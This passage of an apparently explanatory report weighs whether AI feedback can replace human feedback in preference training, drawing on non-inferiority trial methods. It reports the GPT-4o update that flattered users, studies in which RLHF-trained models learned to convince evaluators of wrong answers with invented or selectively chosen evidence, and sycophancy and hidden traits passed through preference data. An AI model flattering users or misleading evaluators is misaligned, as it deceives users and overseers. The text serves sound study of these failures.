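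Outside researchers have even less information. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, collected more than 82,000 human ratings of how harmful eight models' answers were. Prompts designed to provoke harmful answers worked more often on newer GPT and Claude models than on older ones. This isn't clear evidence against AI feedback, because Ford and colleagues had no access to the developers' data or procedures and caution that they can't attribute the differences to particular training methods.

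The public record probably also leaves out many failures. Suppose 20 teams try AI feedback, and eight get worse models and quietly go back to human labels. The public then sees 12 products trained with AI feedback, all apparently successful. Teams that try a new way of using human feedback and fail have just as little reason to announce it. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of one failure in 2025, after the failure had reached ChatGPT's users.

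### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

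Users' ratings were part of the cause. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The other changes involved memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

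A simple example shows how changes that look safe separately can cause trouble together. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one on the primary reward, but 2 points less on rewards for pleasing the user. If pleasing the user counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer leads by

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points

Now suppose two teams each test a change that raises this share from zero to 20%. Both find that honest answers still win. With both changes in place the share is 40%, and the honest answer loses by 0.2 points. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its weights.)

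OpenAI's evaluation had the same weakness as its training. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used the model. These users seemed to like it. But if people reward flattery during training, they will probably also reward it in a test like this. A non-inferiority trial that measured only users' approval might well have found the new version superior.

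Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it chose the numbers. Afterwards it decided to add sycophancy tests and to let problems of this kind block a launch, even when users' ratings are good.

The incident is good evidence that users' ratings can make a model more sycophantic, but it doesn't show that human feedback is worse than AI feedback. The primary reward had been limiting the sycophancy that users' ratings encouraged, and OpenAI didn't specify who or what supplied that reward. It could have been AI feedback or another kind of human feedback, from trained labellers. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment, and several changes happened at once.

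Sycophancy remains a problem in newer models, including those of other companies. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 sometimes gives in when a user insists on something false, even though it has the correct information. It does so less often than most other recent Claude models, but more often than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

### What people reward when they can't check

Researchers had found similar faults in human feedback before the ChatGPT incident. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. People, and reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

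A confident style can also mislead human annotators. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive a model's answers were and found that an assertive tone distorted annotators' judgement of how many factual errors the answers contained. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains against this kind of weakness. They used reinforcement learning to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, with automated stand-ins for human approval as rewards. Because both tasks have right answers, the researchers could check whether people judged the models' answers correctly.

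After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that human evaluators judged correct rose by 24 percentage points for questions and 18 for programs. Some of the models' arguments used invented or selectively chosen evidence. The evaluators had between 3 and 10 minutes for each answer. Experts with unlimited time would probably have caught more of the errors, but preference labellers rarely have unlimited time either.

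Suppose that in a non-inferiority trial, a human-feedback policy answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. Hurried evaluators approve 90% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, for a total of 75 approvals. An AI-feedback policy that behaves the same way also gets 75 and passes as non-inferior. But both policies are good at disguising their mistakes, so matching human feedback is too low a standard in this case.

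Suppose AI feedback trains a more honest policy. It answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and its mistakes are easier to spot, so the evaluators approve 90% of its correct answers but only 30% of its wrong ones. It gets 66 approvals, 9 fewer than the human-feedback policy, and fails a test with a 5-point margin even though it is right more often. Investigators would then reject an improvement because it departed from human feedback. To avoid this, they need some tasks with known answers, or evaluators with much more time and better tools than the labellers had.

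AI feedback isn't necessarily better than human feedback, because AI judges have faults of their own and can also learn people's faults from human labels or written instructions. Moonshot's rubrics for Kimi K2 discouraged answers that hedged or commented on their own quality. Its researchers acknowledged that this could favour confident answers even when a question was ambiguous. Hosking and colleagues found a similar bias in human annotators.

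### Which humans should be the control

The choice of human labellers for the active control can decide whether AI feedback passes a non-inferiority test. Suppose careful evaluators compare three policies with the SFT baseline. The policy trained on AI feedback wins 64% of comparisons, the one trained on crowd workers' labels wins 62%, and the one trained on specialists' labels wins 70%. In a large enough trial with a 5-point margin, AI feedback would be non-inferior to the crowd workers' labels but not to the specialists' labels.

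Users know what they wanted from an answer, and they are numerous and cost almost nothing. But as Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out, nobody pays them to be careful, and a developer can't easily check their choices on millions of different questions. Cai and Li propose showing users answers from two models of unequal quality. The chance that a user picks the better model's answer is

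½ + η(μ − ½)

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick it, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 70%, someone who clicks at random picks the better model half the time, and someone with an attentiveness of 0.5 picks it 60% of the time. The developer can estimate η from each user's history and discard the careless users' labels.

Cai and Li's method would not have solved the problem with ChatGPT's ratings. A user who always rewards flattery isn't careless, and if the stronger model also flatters more, the method would classify that user as highly attentive. Unfiltered user ratings are therefore a poor control for claims about honesty, though they are useful evidence of what people enjoy.

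Crowd workers are easier to supervise because a developer can give them instructions, include questions with known answers and stop using workers who do badly. They may still lack the knowledge or time to check a difficult answer, and the studies of sycophancy and assertiveness suggest that they then rely partly on how it sounds. Crowd workers are the right control for a developer that currently uses them and wants to know whether replacing them with AI feedback would make its model worse, but finding AI feedback non-inferior to theirs would not support a claim about human feedback in general.

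Experts should do better on questions in their own field, but their judgments aren't necessarily a reliable standard. The safety researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues at first agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, so a study that uses experts as a control has to test whether their labels contain a consistent signal.

Developers can also make better use of scarce expertise by asking experts to write criteria for a model to apply. Physicians wrote the scoring rubrics for HealthBench, one of the evaluations that OpenAI's researchers used in their experiment on beneficial traits. This is a sensible use of physicians' time but a poor human control for testing AI feedback, because if a model applies the criteria in both arms, the trial compares two versions of AI feedback. The experts in the human arm have to judge the answers themselves.

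Panels can remove some individual mistakes. If people are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But voting makes things worse when the same wrong answer persuades most people. If a persuasive wrong answer leaves each person a 40% chance of choosing correctly, a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

Discussion can help in such cases, because one person who notices an invented quotation can show it to the others. But it can also make people agree for bad reasons, such as deferring to the most confident member, so more agreement afterwards doesn't by itself show that their judgements improved. Investigators should record each person's judgement before the discussion and use questions with known answers to check whether the changes were improvements.

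Deliberation is too expensive for most training data. At Lee and colleagues' estimated prices, five human labels for one pair would cost more than 50 times as much as one AI label, even without paying for discussion. A developer could still afford panels for a smaller set of difficult or high-stakes prompts, where individual labellers are most likely to be fooled.

A developer deciding whether to replace its current labellers should use those labellers as the control, provided their labels improve the model at all. If it wants to tell the public that AI feedback is as good as human feedback, without specifying whose, it should compare AI feedback with the best human feedback it could realistically collect. For a medical assistant, that probably means physicians who have time to check the answers, with panels for cases where they disagree.

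## Repeated substitution: how small losses can add up

A developer that wants to replace its current labellers should normally use them as the control. But once it has switched to AI feedback, its current labellers are models, so the next trial compares AI with AI. If each new labeller is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, a series of successful trials can erase the benefit human feedback originally provided. Medical statisticians have worried about this problem, which they call biocreep, since at least 2003.

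### The worst case and how likely it is

Suppose human feedback adds 20 points to the win rate over the SFT baseline. One developer requires each new labeller to keep at least half of its predecessor's effect. Another allows each new labeller to lose up to 3 points. The table shows how much of the effect remains if every new labeller is as bad as the rule permits.

| Substitutions | Effect left if each keeps half | Effect left if each loses 3 points |
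|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 17 |
| 2 | 5 | 14 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 11 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 8 |

Under the half-effect rule, three substitutions can leave only 12.5% of the original benefit. Under the 3-point rule, four can remove 12 of the 20 points, and seven can make the policy worse than the baseline. The 3-point margin also allows a larger proportional loss as the effect shrinks, from 15% of the original effect to 27% of the 11 points left before the fourth substitution.

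These are worst cases. A substitute that is worse by the full margin has a 2.5% chance of passing, so four in a row would pass about once in 2.6 million attempts.

Smaller losses are a more realistic danger. Large trials are good at blocking losses bigger than the margin, but they also tend to pass smaller ones. Suppose each of four substitutes loses 1.5 points and the margin is 3. With about 4,900 comparisons for each policy, each substitute has a 37% chance of passing, and all four pass about 2% of the time. With 17,000, each has about an 85% chance, and all four pass roughly half the time, for a total loss of 6 points.

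### Whether it has happened in medicine

New treatments don't seem to be worse, on average, than the ones they replace. In *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) searched for the results of every eligible non-inferiority trial on a large register and found them for 63 of 74 completed trials. On average, the new treatments did slightly better than the standard ones. They concluded that biocreep was "not imminent, at least on average", though they still saw a serious risk that individual trials would lead to the approval of worse treatments.

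In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014), from the same group, estimated that risk by simulating 174 real trials 10,000 times each, using the trials' own margins and sample sizes. The margins filtered out some treatments that were truly worse than the standard, but far from all of them. If half of all candidates were worse, 36% of those that passed were worse too, and if 69% of candidates were worse, the share rose to 52%.

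Gladstone and Vach therefore propose a third margin, M3, alongside M1 and M2. It is narrow enough that fewer than half of the treatments that pass are worse than the standard, even when 69% of candidates are worse. They concede that the true share of worse candidates is probably nearer to half, since two reviews of real trials found an average difference close to zero.

These studies measure single substitutions, so they can't show what happened along any particular chain of substitutions. An average of zero across medicine could also hide a decline in one field. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises this concern about stents and artificial valves, which manufacturers may test only against earlier generations. Some of the trials set margins that allowed the new treatment more than 1.5 times the risk of the old one. If each of three successive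 treatments had 1.5 times the risk of the one before, the last would have almost 3.4 times the original risk. The review describes a danger of decline but doesn't report a measured one.

### When simulated drugs lost their effect

In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated chains of trials. Each chain began with a placebo-controlled trial of an effective drug, followed by ten non-inferiority trials, each testing a new drug that had to keep at least half of the current standard's effect. They ran 1,000 chains for each set of assumptions and counted those in which a useless or nearly useless drug passed.

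| Assumptions | Chains in which such a drug passed |
|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant, and new drugs are on average as good as the first | 0% to 0.6% |
| Each drug's effect stays constant, but new drugs are on average much weaker than the first | 0% to 6.0% |
| Drugs' effects shrink from trial to trial | 0% to 16.3% |
| Effects shrink, and new drugs are on average slightly weaker than the current standard (one example) | 23.3% |

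Creep was rare when the constancy assumption held. To break that assumption, Everson-Stewart and Emerson reduced the share of patients the drugs could help from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. A weak drug then looked about as good as the standard, because neither did much for most patients. Larger trials did less to prevent creep than they had when the assumption held.

The example in the last row is the closest to AI feedback. When new drugs' effects varied around a fixed average slightly below the first drug's effect, a nearly useless drug never passed. When they varied around a point slightly below the effect of whichever drug was then the standard, one passed in 23.3% of chains. Developers often build a new labeller from an existing one or train it to imitate one, so its quality probably depends on its predecessor's in a similar way.

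Everson-Stewart and Emerson also found that in the failed chains, the first trial had tended to overestimate the original drug's effect, and every later trial relied on that estimate. Results were even worse when trials treated the control's estimated effect as exact, with nearly useless drugs passing in 48% of chains in the worst setting.

A drug can also lose much of its effect without becoming useless. Odem-Davis and Fleming (2015), in *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials*, counted it as harm if a new drug kept too little of the standard drug's effect, as a weaker antibiotic for pneumonia would. The risk of this harm could be high even when constancy held, depending on the margin, how investigators chose the control, and any bias in the estimate of the control's effect. A well-run chain of trials is therefore unlikely to end with a useless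 drug, but it can much more easily end with one that is noticeably worse than the original.

The risk rises further when the treatments get mixed, as when human labellers copy a chatbot's choices. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other arm's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Over four trials of substitutes that are each worse by the full margin, the chance that at least one passes would rise from about 10% to about 30%.

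### Comparing every substitute with the original

The standard remedy is to keep the reference point fixed. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* (Lev, Borovoi and colleagues, 2026) recommends basing margins at least partly on the established drug's own placebo-controlled trials, not only on its result in an earlier comparison with another drug. Odem-Davis and Fleming say the control should also be the best available treatment, which isn't necessarily the newest.

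If human feedback originally had an effect of 20 points and the total allowed loss is 3, every substitute must keep at least 17 points, no matter how many substitutions are made. If the first keeps 18.5, the second can lose only another 1.5.

Adding up the results of successive trials is a poor way to check this because their uncertainties also accumulate. Suppose the original effect and each of four later differences have a standard error of 1 point. The estimated effect of the fourth substitute over the baseline then has a standard error of √5, or about 2.2 points, so its 95% interval extends more than 4 points either way, which is too wide to rule out a total loss of 3 points. Comparing the fourth substitute directly with the baseline and the original treatment avoids this accumulated error.

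Another solution is to test the whole chain at once. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* does this for researchers looking for the shortest course of treatment that still works. If they tested one slightly shorter course after another, each course that succeeded would become the control for the next. Putting all the durations in the same trial avoids this.

Model developers can use this design more easily than doctors can, because they can keep the SFT baseline and train a new policy from it with each labeller in the chain, including people. The constancy assumption also applies to the anchor, so they will need fresh human labels from time to time.

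### A chain of AI labellers

Suppose a developer finds that model A's labels agree well with people's. Because A's labels are cheap, the developer then checks model B against A, C against B, and D against C. Parts of such chains already exist. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale trained small AI judges to imitate a much larger one, and Anthropic's Claude models rank possible responses to help train later Claude models.

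If each model copies its predecessor's choices but flips 10% of them at random, every study comparing a model with its predecessor will show 90% agreement. But agreement with people will fall from 90% for A to 82% for B, 76% for C and 70% for D.

This loss is random and need not last. A model that learns from enough labels can average out the flips, as the tiny labeller in Tao and Li's experiments may have done.

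Drift in one direction is more dangerous. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an AI labeller's reward for an answer x as

R*(x) + δ(x)

where R* is the true reward and δ is a consistent bias, for example towards long or confident answers. The survey warns that repeated rounds of training can reinforce such biases. If each labeller copied its predecessor's bias and added one of its own, the fourth would reward R* + δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄.

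Suppose people score an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, which in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model means they prefer it 73% of the time. Each labeller in the chain adds another 0.3 points for flattery. Preference for the honest answer falls to 67%, 60%, 52% and finally 45%, so the fourth labeller favours flattery. If only a tenth of the pairs offered this choice, each step would change less than 1% of all labels, and an ordinary agreement study would not detect it. If the four biases had random directions, they would partly cancel, and their typical total would be 0.6 points (0.3 × √4) instead of 1.2.

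*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse. This is too simple, because people consistently reward some faults, including flattery. But it suggests why a chain of AI labellers could look more reliable than people at every step and still end up further from what people want.

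The developer might notice the drift if the evaluation stayed the same. But a developer that adopts a new labeller may also use it, or a closely related model, to judge the finished policies. The fourth labeller in the example would rate a flattering policy above an honest one, although people would prefer the honest answers 73% of the time. The developer would see scores rise as the policies got worse. Judges also tend to favour text from their own model family, which would hide the loss further. Drug trials are less exposed to this problem because a new heart drug doesn't change how investigators count deaths.

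### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Models can also pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. For example, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same original model, on the rest. After this training, the student often named the owl as its favourite animal.

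In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect came from one fine-tuning method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains about 65,500. A higher rank lets training change the model in more ways. Nief and colleagues found that the trait transferred best at intermediate ranks and did not transfer with full fine-tuning.

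They also found that the effect depended on context. One student trained on data from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt (standing instructions) as in training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

The claim about LoRA has not held up well. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) pointed out in November that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned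 student. But with 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

LoRA therefore makes subliminal learning possible with less data but isn't necessary for it. The finding about context still holds, because Feng and colleagues tested their student models with the same default system prompt they used in training.

These experiments show that inspecting data can miss an inherited trait, but they are only indirect evidence about AI feedback. A favourite animal is a much simpler trait than honesty, and number sequences are not preference labels. Transfer through numbers is also weak unless the teacher and student start from the same model. If the same holds for preference labels, developers that use one version of a model to train the next are most at risk of passing on unnoticed traits.

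### Hidden signals in preference data

Logit-linear selection, a method that Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced in 2026, comes closer to preference training. The researcher starts with an existing preference dataset and a system prompt that describes a trait, such as "You really love owls". For each pair, a teacher model measures how far the prompt shifts it towards the preferred answer:

w = [log P(preferred, with prompt) − log P(rejected, with prompt)] − [log P(preferred, no prompt) − log P(rejected, no prompt)]

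The researcher trains a student with DPO on the pairs with the highest w. No model writes new text, and the answers don't have to mention the trait.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used this method with a prompt describing sycophancy to select 25,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset. The student trained on these pairs became more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. The teacher and student may not need to start from the same model. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, cite work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered many topics.

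Blank and colleagues deliberately selected their pairs, so their experiment shows what preference data can transmit, but not how often this happens by accident. Still, an AI labeller chooses the preferred answer in each pair, and a slight but consistent bias in those choices could have a similar effect.

Preference training usually penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, but this may not help. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with selected data, a stronger penalty increased the transfer of the trait. With the weakest penalty they tried on one dataset, the students barely acquired it. Their explanation is that a simple change, such as liking owls, lets the model fit the data without moving far.

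Hu and colleagues also developed SALVE, a method that looks for hidden traits by searching for a written system prompt that makes the original model fit the dataset better, without any fine-tuning. On number sequences, the prompt it found named the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 runs. SALVE sometimes found the trait in data that had not affected the student trained on them. Changing how the student was trained could then bring out the trait, so a dataset that did not affect one student is not necessarily safe for the next.

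### Sycophancy from ordinary-looking preferences

The best evidence of drift in one direction comes from a real training recipe, OLMo 3's, in which Ai2 assumed that Qwen3-32B's answers were better than Qwen3-0.6B's. Blank and colleagues tested how this assumption affected the sycophancy of a 7-billion-parameter version, which got about half its preference data this way. They asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, challenged its answers in 11 ways, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one.

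| Preference training for OLMo 3 7B | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None (SFT baseline) | 12% |
| Full preference dataset | 32% |
| Only pairs that prefer Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-0.6B | 35% |
| The same pairs with the preferences reversed | 0.6% |

Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B on this test, and the student seems to have learned the difference between them. Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment with other teachers, making 15 training runs in all. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

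Reading the data would not have revealed the sycophancy. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to a false correction. Where exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 examples that a leading detection method identified as most responsible did not reduce the sycophancy.

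This is strong evidence that a trait can pass from one model to another through preference data that look harmless, but weaker evidence against AI labellers. Human labellers might also have preferred the larger model's answers in most pairs, and training on their choices could have had much the same result. The source of the answers matters as well as the source of the labels, so replacing an AI labeller with people wouldn't necessarily stop the drift.

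Preference training does not always increase sycophancy this much. Training on only the other main part of OLMo 3's preference data, in which a GPT judge compared answers from many models, produced less than half of the increase. Tülu 3, whose preference data also came from a GPT judge and a pool of models, became slightly less sycophantic on this test during preference training. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing preferred and rejected answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy. They tested only one kind of sycophancy and only students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

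### What happens over several generations

Most of these experiments test a single step from teacher to student, and later steps in a chain may have different effects. If Blank and colleagues' finding holds, the next change in sycophancy depends on the contrast between the next pair of teachers. Suppose a developer used the 32% model for preferred answers and its own 12% baseline for rejected ones. The logarithm of the ratio of these percentages is about 1.0, compared with 3.1 for the two Qwen models, so training should increase sycophancy less. Reversing the pair should reduce it.

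Developers can also limit drift by returning to a training signal that doesn't depend on the previous model, such as the checkable tasks Moonshot used for Kimi K2's critic. This protects the critic's judgement of mathematics and code better than its judgement of tone or tact, where there is no answer to check.

Successive generations of real models show both improvement and drift. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models' behaviour with people's in a range of experiments. In the Qwen family, newer base models (those before any fine-tuning or preference training) behaved more like people than older ones did. But later training stages made the models less human-like, and this effect grew in newer generations.

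The widening gap can't be attributed to AI feedback, because developers changed their data, methods and amount of training at the same time. Behaving less like the average person can also be an improvement, for instance when a model makes fewer reasoning errors. The result for base models is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, which is that each generation must drift further from people because its web training data contains more text written by earlier models.

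## A trial that would support the claim

No experiment so far appears to have compared human and AI feedback with a margin fixed in advance, several training runs per arm, and a check that the evaluation can detect a loss as large as the margin. The protocol proposed below includes all three. Its examples use a margin of 3 percentage points, but investigators would have to derive their own from past trials of human feedback.

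### Four arms from one baseline

Investigators start with one SFT baseline and 50,000 prompts newer than its training data. The baseline generates two answers to each prompt, and every arm that needs labels uses the same pairs.

| Arm | Source of the labels |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | The kind of people named in the claim, such as trained crowd workers or physicians |
| AI feedback | One AI labeller with fixed instructions |
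| No feedback | None, because this arm is the SFT baseline itself |
| Degraded feedback | The human labels, with a known share reversed at random |

The investigators use pilot runs to find how many labels they have to reverse at random to cause a loss of about 4 points, slightly more than the margin. Random reversals don't imitate every fault, so the investigators also train one policy on labels that reward agreement with users' mistakes, and check that the safety tests detect the problem.

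The three trained arms use the same algorithm and the same starting weights, including for the reward models. Lee and colleagues started their reward models for summaries from different weights. Using the same penalty for moving away from the baseline could still favour one arm, because noisier labels produce smaller reward gaps. In the pilot, investigators therefore try the same short list of penalties and training lengths in each arm. Human evaluators who take no further part in the trial pick the best setting for each arm, and every final run stops at the step chosen in the pilot. This prevents AI judges from influencing the choice of checkpoint, and prevents anyone from choosing one after seeing the results of a final run.

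Other human evaluators then compare the final answers without knowing which policy produced them. These evaluators need more time and better tools than the labellers had, or answers from both policies could mislead them in the same way. AI judges from a different model family than the AI labeller and the policies score the same answers and many more, but the human verdict decides the result. If the AI judges favour the policy trained on AI feedback by several points more than people do, they may share some of the AI labeller's preferences.

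### Defining the question

A trial's estimand is the exact quantity it is designed to estimate. The EMA's draft describes an estimand by its population, treatments, outcome and summary measure, and by rules for handling events during the trial that could change what the outcome means, such as a patient stopping treatment.

For AI feedback, the population could be requests from a particular product's users. The outcome is which policy's answer a careful evaluator prefers. The summary is the AI-feedback policy's win rate against the human-feedback policy, averaged over requests and training runs. Equally good policies would each win 50% of the time, so with a 3-point margin, non-inferiority requires the whole confidence interval for the win rate to lie above 47%.

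The trial needs a rule for training runs that collapse. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with four runs at each size. In two of the runs at the smallest size, the model earned high rewards by writing words with no spaces between them. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the summaries from these two runs to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

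The EMA wants the analysis to include nearly every patient who entered the trial, and by that standard a collapsed training run counts. But a developer would notice the text a collapsed run produces and train again. If the claim is about policies that developers would release, investigators can restart any run whose divergence from the baseline exceeds a limit set in advance. They have to apply the same limit to every arm. They also have to publish the number of restarts, because a method that often collapses costs more to use.

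The trial also needs a rule for human labellers who copy a chatbot's choices. The EMA warns against analysing patients who switch to the other arm's treatment as if they had stayed on the one they were assigned. Investigators should likewise not count copied labels as human feedback, and should replace them with new human ones.

### Equal labels or equal budgets

If the AI arm passes a trial that gives both arms 50,000 labels, the result supports the claim that AI labels are about as useful as human labels, one for one. But developers have budgets, and AI labels are cheaper. At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023, 50,000 human labels cost $33,500, which would buy about 560,000 AI labels. If the AI arm passes a trial with equal budgets, the result supports the claim that a developer can switch to AI labels without a meaningful loss at that level of spending.

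A trial with equal numbers of labels and one with equal budgets can give opposite results. Suppose the AI's labels match the human ones except that 30% are flipped at random. For close comparisons, each AI label is then worth 16% as much as a human label. If both arms get 50,000 labels, the AI arm has the equivalent of 8,000 human labels and may well fail. With equal budgets, it has the equivalent of about 90,000 and may win.

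Systematic errors in the AI labels can have the reverse effect. A reward model trained on more examples can learn the AI labeller's bias more precisely, so AI feedback could pass a trial that gives both arms the same number of labels but fail one that gives them the same budget.

Both trials can share a human-feedback arm, so testing both questions takes one additional AI-feedback arm. Investigators should name the main question in advance. They should also include the cost of any human labels used to choose the AI arm's prompt in that arm's total, and use current prices.

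The equal-budget trial would benefit from an arm that mixes human and AI labels, because spending the whole budget on one kind may not be the best use of it. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a method by Miranda and colleagues that predicts which pairs most need human labels and sends the rest to a model. They tested it on reward models and on choosing the best of several answers, but not on training policies.

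### How many comparisons

If the two policies are truly equal, the number of direct comparisons needed for 80% power and a one-sided error rate of 2.5% is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / M²

where M is the margin as a fraction and 0.25 is the variance of a single comparison with a 50% chance of either result.

| Margin | The interval for AI feedback's win rate must lie above | Independent comparisons |
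|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 45% | 780 |
| 3 points | 47% | 2,200 |
| 2 points | 48% | 4,900 |
| 1 point | 49% | 19,600 |

Each independent comparison needs a different prompt, so three people judging the same pair of answers don't count as three independent comparisons. The margin also has to be on the right scale. If the human-feedback policy beats the SFT baseline 70% of the time, a policy that wins 47% of direct comparisons with it should beat the baseline about 67.4% of the time under the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula. Falling 3 points short of 50% in direct comparisons therefore corresponds to a win rate against the baseline that is 2.6 points lower.

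### Why one training run per arm is not enough

These numbers are enough to compare two particular policies, but a claim about AI feedback concerns the policies that the method tends to produce. Retraining the same model with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the data, gives a somewhat different policy. The training run is therefore the unit of replication, as the patient is in a drug trial. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) adopts this rule explicitly and treats checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run.

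Suppose AI feedback is truly worse by the full 3-point margin, and scores vary between training runs within each arm with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Investigators train one policy per arm and collect 19,600 comparisons. A confidence interval that accounts only for sampling error in the comparisons extends 0.7 points either way, so AI feedback passes if its measured loss is below 2.3 points. But random variation between the two training runs can shift the measured loss by 4 points in either direction. AI feedback would therefore pass about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

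To allow for this, let σ be the standard deviation between runs and s the standard error with which the evaluation measures each run. The number of runs needed in each arm is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(σ² + s²) / M²

If σ is 1.5 points, s is 1 and M is 3, the trial needs 5.7 runs per arm, which rounds up to six. Investigators can pair each AI-feedback run with a human-feedback run and collect about 1,250 comparisons per pair. Even with unlimited comparisons, the trial would still need four runs per arm.

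Six pairs is a minimum, because the formula treats σ as known. If investigators have to estimate σ from the trial's own pairs, they need about eight for 80% power. For an 80% chance of passing on both the main outcome and one equally demanding safety outcome, they need about ten.

Ten runs on the same human labels still can't show how much the result depends on that group of labellers. Collecting a new set of labels for every run would cost $335,000, while recruiting two separate groups and using each group's labels for five runs would cost $67,000.

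### How much training runs differ

Published estimates of how much scores vary between repeated training runs differ widely, and none comes from a comparison of human and AI labels. At the low end, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding models with reinforcement learning three times per setting. The standard deviation was below 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. *SD-Search* (2026) found a standard deviation of about 0.8 points over five runs of a small model that learned to use a search engine.

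*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) is closer to the proposed trial, because it measured the win rates of policies trained with DPO. Across four runs, the win rate had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, but the policies won 95.7% of comparisons against an old model. When a win rate is this close to 100%, a small change in it reflects a larger change in quality than the same change would near 50%, where the equivalent standard deviation is about 2.4 points.

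In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found much more variation when they fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes before they repeated one with three seeds. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a wider range than any difference they had been trying to explain.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per arm for a 3-point margin | Example |
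|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3 | Coding, 32 billion parameters |
| 1.0 points | 4 | Coding, 7 billion parameters |
| 1.5 points | 6 | Assumption in the proposed trial |
| 2.4 points | 12 | DPO, converted to an even split |
| 4.4 points | 36 | Reasoning in Greek |

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval around the Greek figure of 4.4 is about 2.3 to 28. The Greek model may also fail occasionally rather than vary steadily, since two runs were nearly identical and the third did far worse on logic and following the requested answer format.

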